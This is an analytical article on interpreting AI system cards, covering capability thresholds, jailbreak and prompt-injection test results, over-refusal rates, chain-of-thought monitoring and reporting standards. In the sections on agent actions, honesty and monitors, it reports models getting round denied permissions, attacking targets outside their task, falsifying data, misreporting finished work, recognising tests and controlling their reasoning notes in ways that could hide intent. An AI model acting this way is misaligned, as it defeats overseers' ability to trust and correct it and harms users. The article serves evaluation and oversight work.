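Ten attempts were enough to show that the earlier checkpoint can complete the range under AISI's conditions, because it succeeded three times. A threshold based on whether a model can do something at all requires only one success. Attackers may also be able to try repeatedly. At a success rate of 30 per cent, ten independent attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, and at 7 per cent the chance is about half. Ten failures would be weaker evidence, since they would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 per cent.

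A card that reports a 30 per cent success rate should say whether the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts or 300 of 1,000, because fewer attempts make the estimate less certain. A confidence interval covers only random variation between attempts. More attempts wouldn't show whether the simulated network used in the test resembles a well-defended company network, or whether different software around the model would have raised its score.

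### Three frameworks and their cards

Each of the three largest developers has a framework that determines which tests appear in its cards and what the results can trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It has two levels, High and Critical, and the card rates the model in each category. Astra is High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement. The card lists each test under the level it is meant to inform, which makes the card fairly easy to check. OpenAI keeps the full argument about safeguards in an internal report and publishes a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.

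Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once worked similarly, with thresholds that a model had either crossed or not. Version 3, from February 2026, puts less weight on those yes-or-no findings and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models together, and each system card describes what a new model changes. If a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous report. The first report under version 3 assessed both the models' capabilities and the measures against misuse.

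Keeping the general argument about risk in a separate report suits a company that releases a model every few weeks, because each system card need not repeat it in full. But readers can't judge a card without also reading the report. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, for example, refers to the August Risk Report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model is low.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that a model prompts closer study before it reaches a dangerous level. A Google model card may therefore report that a model reached an alert threshold but not the level itself. Google keeps its model cards short and has described these tests at greater length in separate reports. In his review *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview for Gemini 3 Pro named many tests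 without giving the results. He found several cases of the same problem in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Across Anthropic's biological and chemical tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and didn't improve on several of that model's weaknesses. Anthropic judged that those weaknesses disqualify a model from CB-2 because they limit how far it can stand in for scarce human experts. This judgement doesn't follow from the test scores alone, since Anthropic also had to decide which failures would matter to a team developing a new weapon, and how much.

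Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for general use, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The finding on Opus 5.5 depends on Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1, so any mistake in that judgement carries over to it.

Anthropic used a similar comparison in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the reasoning that if a stronger model hasn't crossed a threshold, a similar or weaker one probably hasn't either. The method is sensible for a single comparison but could mislead over a series of them, because each model might differ only modestly from the last while the newest was far ahead of the one Anthropic originally examined in depth. A company that relies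 on comparison should state in the card when it last tested a model directly against the threshold.

CB-2 has also changed. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic originally asked whether a model could significantly help people trying to make a novel weapon, and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. He calls the new test strictly harder to meet and objects that it treats elite expertise as the only obstacle that counts. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card but a revision in the policy itself.

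"Revision" is the better word for the change if a model could meet the old description and fail the new one. Anthropic hasn't hidden the change, since the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August list an updated threshold for novel weapons. But the reasons for the Opus 5.5 finding depend on the newer wording, so readers can't assume that "not CB-2" means the same thing in an older card.

The safeguards don't depend entirely on the label. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that researchers whose work they obstruct can apply for verified access. For cybersecurity, Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities, but it set a temporarily wider margin against attempts to bypass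 its filters. Most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a test score. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. "Hardened" means that the owner has added defences beyond the usual ones.

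On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had run more tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. A company needs only doubt to make the first claim, but it needs positive evidence to make the second.

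Part of that evidence comes from tests that OpenAI or Irregular, a security company, ran on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios that the model solved at least once (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
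| Sandbox Bench: software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

The table shows a large improvement over an earlier model, but that doesn't establish which level the new model has reached. OpenAI's expert-led assessments bear more directly on the definition. Its specialists gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate work to. They supervised for safety but could not offer expertise or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the release version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also succeeded against a hardened operating-system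 kernel, the core of the system, within 12 hours.

OpenAI had to make several judgements to reach "Critical". One browser and one kernel aren't obviously "many" systems, even counting the flaws Irregular reported in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. The experts' request to try the release version was a small human intervention, although it contained no technical help. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or the longer runs with 64 helpers may explain why their results differed. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI is withholding the names and configurations of its targets while their makers fix the flaws.

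The determination is still reasonable. If OpenAI had waited until Astra succeeded against every kind of defended system, the threshold would have come too late to be useful, and the company had promised stronger safeguards at this level both during development and before release. OpenAI also had less commercial reason to overstate the danger than to understate it, since the finding meant restricting its own product, although a claim of unprecedented ability is also good advertising. The evidence best supports the claim that Astra can attack some well-defended software with very little human help. OpenAI estimates that it can attack many such systems.

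### When models outgrow the tests

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. On ExploitBench, for example, Astra reached 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models now do too well on them, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology sets for the same reason.

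Saturation causes the most trouble when a developer wants to show that a model is below a threshold. Developers usually make such tests easier than the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test would presumably fail at the task too. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer make this argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model can do the dangerous task. Someone then has to judge how far the threshold is above the highest level of ability the test can measure.

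In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability and that its finding on this ability rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

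A survey like this has some value because the employees use the model every day on the work in question and see failures that no benchmark includes. But there are only 16 of them, they work for the company that wants to release the model, and their answers depend on what each understands by "replacement". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next generation. In his review of Opus 5 that summer, he objected that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was going "on vibes", and he saw no sign of a remedy. His November review of a newer model, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was no less critical of Anthropic on autonomy and headed that section "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

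Anthropic has responded by acknowledging that judgement is involved and widening the evidence for it. For Opus 5.5, it also looked at the pace of its own work. Its internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of development, and external testing was consistent with its conclusion. This is better than relying on a survey alone because the company can at least try to measure a doubling. However, the evidence comes late, since the pace of work rises only after people have started using the model.

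OpenAI has tried to replace the tests. For self-improvement, it now uses 41 real bugs from its own research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent of them, which OpenAI places below its threshold for High. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI commissioned or obtained unpublished laboratory data so that no model could have seen the answers. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests. Its best score on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about which viruses can enter which cells, a helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

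These tests still depend on expert judgement, which now goes into setting the marks. OpenAI set three of the four partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It describes them as preliminary and expects to change them. But a published mark has an advantage over a general impression of the model, because outsiders can argue about whether 0.60 is too high and ask why if OpenAI later raises it.

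## Reporting behaviour, safeguards and known failures

The bank's chatbot might give a wrong answer about a fee, refuse to discuss a stolen card, or make a payment the customer never approved. These failures are more likely than a customer asking it how to grow a virus. System cards cover both kinds of risk, along with the safeguards meant to reduce them. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on harmful requests, attempts to get round safeguards, health, factual errors, monitoring, and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend). Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, the safety of agents, and alignment.

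Each company writes its own tests, so a reader can usually compare a model with its predecessor but not with a competitor's. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, Mowshowitz proposed that every lab also run every other lab's tests.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

In a disallowed-content test, the developer sends the model requests that its policies restrict and measures the share of responses that stay within policy. OpenAI calls this the safe completion rate. It ran most of these tests on Astra without the filters that surround the model in its products, but it tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for teenagers switched on. Percentages in the same card can therefore measure either the model alone or the model with safeguards.

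Staying within policy is also a limited standard. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's mental-health tests for GPT-5.5 measured only whether the model broke a rule. He wanted to know whether the response helped the person or made things worse.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on disallowed-content tests, so a system card also needs to report how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). OpenAI plots safety and helpfulness on one chart and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both.

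Over-refusal rates can look negligible until someone converts them into counts. A rate of 0.04 per cent is 400 refusals per million harmless requests. At that rate, the bank's chatbot would turn away about 20 customers a month if it received 50,000 harmless questions, and a service with 100 million such requests a day would refuse 40,000 of them. The average also doesn't show which customers are turned away, and 20 refusals that would hardly matter to the bank if spread over trivial questions would matter if the customers were reporting fraud.

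### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

Any failure rate depends on which requests the developer chose to test. OpenAI draws its main disallowed-content tests from real conversations, but it picked cases that its existing models handled badly, because models had scored almost perfectly on an easier set. OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder set don't represent average use.

Choosing cases this way also gives a new model a small advantage. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 conversations in which the old model made a mistake. A new model that is no better overall will make some of its mistakes in other conversations, so it will get some of the 1,000 right and appear to have improved. Mowshowitz raised this concern about OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users had flagged.

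OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on a sample meant to resemble real traffic. On the hard cases, GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-5.4. On the traffic-like sample, it pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than GPT-5.4, but it was much less likely to present a partial answer as complete or invent a tool's results. Mowshowitz thought the changes roughly cancelled out. OpenAI suggested that false alarms might explain the apparent worsening and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst. He is right when a release depends on the answer, but it remains unsettled whether the worsening was real.

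A sample that resembles real traffic is the better guide to how many users will meet a common problem, but it is poor at finding rare ones. If a serious failure happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing no example. Developers need hard cases to find such failures, although these cases can't show how often the failures happen.

### Attempts to get round the safeguards

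A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's fixed set of attacks has the same bias as the hard conversations, because OpenAI designed the attacks to defeat earlier models. OpenAI generated half of the attacks with a separate attacking program that it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise its training examples.

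Agents face a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. On OpenAI's own test, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its estimates were 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

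Gray Swan's failure rate of 8.5 per cent is higher than OpenAI's 0.21 per cent partly because it allows for repeated attempts. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.21 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 3 per cent of the time, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from harder attacks or different tasks. Gray Swan's figure is more useful for an agent that reads email from strangers, because they can try repeatedly.

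Filters around the model may stop what the model itself lets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for an image generator, reports how well a prompt filter and a filter for finished images work separately and together. If the image filter caught 90 of 100 forbidden pictures and the prompt filter caught 60, including five that the image filter missed, together they would catch 95. The useful figure for the prompt filter would be five, because removing it would let five more forbidden pictures through.

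### Factual errors

OpenAI reports two measures of factual error for Astra: whether a response contains any error, and whether it repeats the error a user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. A third possible measure, the share of individual claims that are wrong, can give a very different impression. According to the GPT-5.5 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that model's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims per response.

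If errors are independent, a model that makes ten claims per answer and gets 2 per cent of them wrong will include at least one error in about 18 per cent of its answers. If it gets only 1.5 per cent wrong but makes thirteen claims per answer, the figure is still about 18 per cent, so someone who relies on the whole answer is no safer than before.

Longer answers also tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' uses of AI, so OpenAI applies a length penalty that reduces Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore check its change log and give the version's date.

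### Unwanted actions by agents

An agent with access to email and payments can do damage without anyone asking it to. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and made sure every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

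| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any unwanted outcome** | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. The second comparison is fairer for users because OpenAI includes the policy by default. The instructions alone prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. They did not reduce Astra's disclosures of data, so a bank that used Astra would need another control for those.

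Other tests measure whether an agent respects a barrier. When a warning or denied permission blocked a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. After a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test that gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

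The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon confirmed that the caution was justified. In its own simulation of difficult cybersecurity tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The card gives GPT-5.6 Sol's result beside almost every other test, but OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings has no figure for that model, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved. The lesson for deployers is to state limits explicitly, since Astra was much less reliable at inferring them.

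### Honesty and the problem of recognised tests

Honesty tests compare what a model reports with what it did. On OpenAI coding tasks designed to elicit false claims of completed work, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

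These results are less reassuring because Astra often suspected that it was being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and a model that does so may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

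A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it may have attacked targets only because it correctly believed they were fake. AISI considers the effect unclear. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task, so such a mistaken belief can cause harm.

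OpenAI's most realistic test uses 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, using tools simulated by software. A monitoring model graded the endings from 0 to 4, where level 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about 630 and 1,350 per million tasks. Neither received any at level 4.

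To allow for evaluation awareness, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags. This check is sensible, but it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it. The replay was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real conversation from a pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. OpenAI adds that work inside the company differs from outside customers' work.

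Anthropic summarised its evidence in an overall verdict in the July card for Claude Opus 5. It had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk, and it found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and in the later Opus 5.5 card its verdict was "low". The two phrases may not describe exactly the same risk, but readers can easily miss a change from "very low" to "low" when no number is attached.

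### What the monitors can see

Monitoring is supposed to catch misbehaviour that testing missed. OpenAI's monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Astra's notes are often shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its notes. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their notes, such as writing only in lowercase, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. OpenAI treats this as a bad sign, because a model that can shape its notes might be able to hide its reasons.

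This also weakens the result of the Codex replay, because the monitor there judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Flags may have fallen partly because Astra's chain of thought revealed less. That is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because if the two models seriously misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also found that Astra's actions, taken alone, were somewhat easier to interpret than its predecessor's.

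A card that describes a monitor should also report how often it works. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5.5 caught 20 of 21 transcripts with level 3 misbehaviour. That is 95 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 76 per cent. When OpenAI widened the test to 63 borderline cases, the share caught fell to 69 per cent. Mowshowitz concluded that the classifier would catch flagrant misbehaviour of the kinds it targets but might miss anything subtler.

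OpenAI reports Astra's decline in monitorability among the main points at the start of the card. It promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but gives no number for that limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a later model had passed it.

### One sentence on training data

OpenAI describes Astra's training data in one sentence, saying only that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It does not give their sources, dates or licences.

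The omission also affects the behavioural results. OpenAI states that it built several alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so those tests could not have been in the training data. For older public tests, readers have no description of the training data to help them judge whether it included the questions or answers.

### A safeguard with its own card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, including images that aren't in any database of known material. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) has sections on the data, the choice of classifier, performance by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations. Even basic performance figures had been hard to find in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that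 platforms had relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers published no such card. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card paper, is one of their co-authors.

Buyers need these details because the tools work differently. Some developers train them on real abuse images under controlled access, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the combined method can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible.

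The two most important measures for such a classifier are recall, the share of abusive images that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how common the abuse is. Suppose a platform checks 10 million images, of which 100 show abuse, and the classifier has 90 per cent recall and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless images. It would flag 90 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 0.9 per cent.

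- It finds 90 of the 100 abusive images and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 images, or about 10,000.
- Its precision is 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000), or about 0.9 per cent.

Reviewers would have to look at about 112 flagged images to find one that showed abuse. If investigators run the same classifier on 10,000 images that people have already reported, and 100 of these show abuse, it again finds 90 but wrongly flags only about 10, so its precision is 90 per cent.

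That is why the results from OpenAI's early partners don't transfer directly to other platforms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one partner, fal, confirmed 72 per cent of high-confidence flags. This figure measures precision, and only for the images the classifier was most certain about. SafetyKit's figure of 90 per cent measures recall for drawings and animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

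OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new one would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. The second estimate follows from the first, because the same number of correct flags among 52 images instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. Reviewers would see roughly half as many images for the same number of children found. Human review is still essential, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged content and report it.

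In the card's most important result, the main signal detected about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that the consequences depend on whether the test images resemble real ones. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate an improvement. In the meantime, platform operators who have read the card know that the classifier may pass an abusive image, and that it is more likely to do so when the child is Black.

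## Judging a system card's claims

A platform operator can use the card for OpenAI's abuse-image classifier straight away, because the classifier does one task and the card gives its detection rates by group. Cards for general-purpose models take more work to use. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, or two hours of reading. Even when two developers report the same test, they may have used different tools or settings.

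Few people have time for all of that, but a reader can judge a single claim without reading the whole card.

### Seven steps for an outside reader

Most of these steps draw on STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). The steps also work for most other tests.

1. Find the exact claim. "The model scored 56 per cent" is a claim about a test. "The model is below our threshold" is a claim about its abilities, and "the model is safe to release" also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", which no single test could establish. Put the claim in one sentence and note which results the developer offers for it.
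2. Identify the model version and the safeguards. Developers sometimes test an earlier checkpoint, which may be less capable than the model they release. The card should state whether the two are identical and, if they aren't, estimate the difference. It should also list the safeguards that were switched on. Removing them doesn't always raise the score: in an earlier OpenAI card, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests.
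3. Check the elicitation and the sample size. Look for the prompts, tools, time limits, number of questions and number of runs, with an interval around the score if the sample is small. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index by Campsie and colleagues, lists Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, as 99.9. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that result with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. With its standard software, on the same day, it got 62.7.
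4. Look for a baseline. Expert scores on the same version of the test are usually the most informative. A comparison with an earlier model shows progress, but it can't show whether either model is dangerous.
5. Check whether the test was in the training data. The best evidence that it wasn't is that the questions are private, or that someone wrote them after training ended. In a test of dangerous knowledge, overlap exaggerates the danger. In a test of honesty or refusals it exaggerates the safety, which is the worse mistake for users.
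6. Find out who ran the test, who chose it, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.
7. Ask what result would have changed the conclusion. Ideally, the developer set the mark before testing and told somebody outside the company. If every possible score would have led to the same conclusion, the test isn't evidence for it.

A claim that fails one of these steps may still be true, but the reader should narrow it to what the evidence supports. For example, "the model can't carry out this attack" becomes "the model didn't carry out this attack in ten attempts with these tools".

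### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford University, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups and covers question sets and similar benchmarks, but not uplift trials or red-teaming.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the card should contain |
|---|---|---|
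| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the active safeguards |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | The number of experts, their qualifications and how long they had |
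| Interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A card gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and none otherwise. For a human baseline, it earns half a point by giving the number of participants and their qualifications, and the full point if it also describes how the testers recruited them. The card gets no credit for information published only elsewhere, such as experts' scores in the academic paper that introduced the test. Few tests need all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

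Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of the time. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, but no single test met more than 11. The best test of o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best test of Claude met 11 of 23, and the best test of Gemini met 5 of 19.

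Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test. Google reported confidence intervals without expert scores, and the other two did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Google's own chart showed only that the model was better than earlier Gemini models. The new comparison slightly favors Gemini on virology, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

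The format of that test also hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, in OpenAI's report. OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Someone who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

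None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of steps in making them. A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

Three reports from one season can't show how well companies report now. OpenAI has since published indicative thresholds for Astra's biology tests, which is close to what Reed and colleagues wanted. They also asked developers to explain how several results combine into one conclusion. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

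A perfect score would show only that a developer had described its tests well. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed. A company could give its model 40 easy textbook questions, describe them perfectly and earn the points. Some criteria give full credit for explaining an omission, so a developer can earn the point by explaining why it never compared its automatic grader with human experts, or why it tried only one set of test conditions. This is sensible for a reporting standard because it rewards candour, but it means that nobody should read the total as a measure of how good the tests are.

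### Evaluation Cards

STREAM grades one document at a time. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers test results on the same model from many sources, including developers, leaderboards and independent testers. In June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. It attaches four signals to the results.

| Signal | What it measures | Main finding |
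|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether a report gives the basic settings needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field form is filled in for each benchmark | The median benchmark scored 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the result | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
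| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations | 94 of 181 comparisons between organisations did (51.9%) |

The reproducibility finding is the most damaging to developers. For an ordinary benchmark, the signal covers only two settings, neither very sensitive: the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, and the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers gave none of the settings and the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of them. Even with both settings, a reader might not be able to reproduce a score, since the signal ignores hardware and random seeds.

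The median completeness score of 10.7 per cent is a poor measure of how well the benchmarks' makers documented them, because it mostly reflects gaps in the website's software-generated descriptions. The website fills in much of the form from these descriptions, which are drawn from papers and data repositories, and it had them for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 per cent and the others 11 per cent.

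Organisations' conflicting scores are a problem. For GPT-5, three organisations reported scores from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent on one mathematics test. But the overall disagreement rate of 51.9 per cent comes from a small and possibly unusual group of results, and some of the disagreements may not be real. When Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 benchmark names, their software had matched only 77.4 per cent correctly, so it may sometimes compare scores from two different tests. The 5 per cent limit also doesn't account for chance.

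Ghosh and colleagues describe their completeness score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor". They give no grades or pass marks, and they warn that developers might still present a high score as proof of a good evaluation. They also plan to add a field for contamination, which the form currently covers only in unscored free text. STREAM has no criterion for contamination either, so a reader who relied on the two standards would miss the fifth step.

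### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

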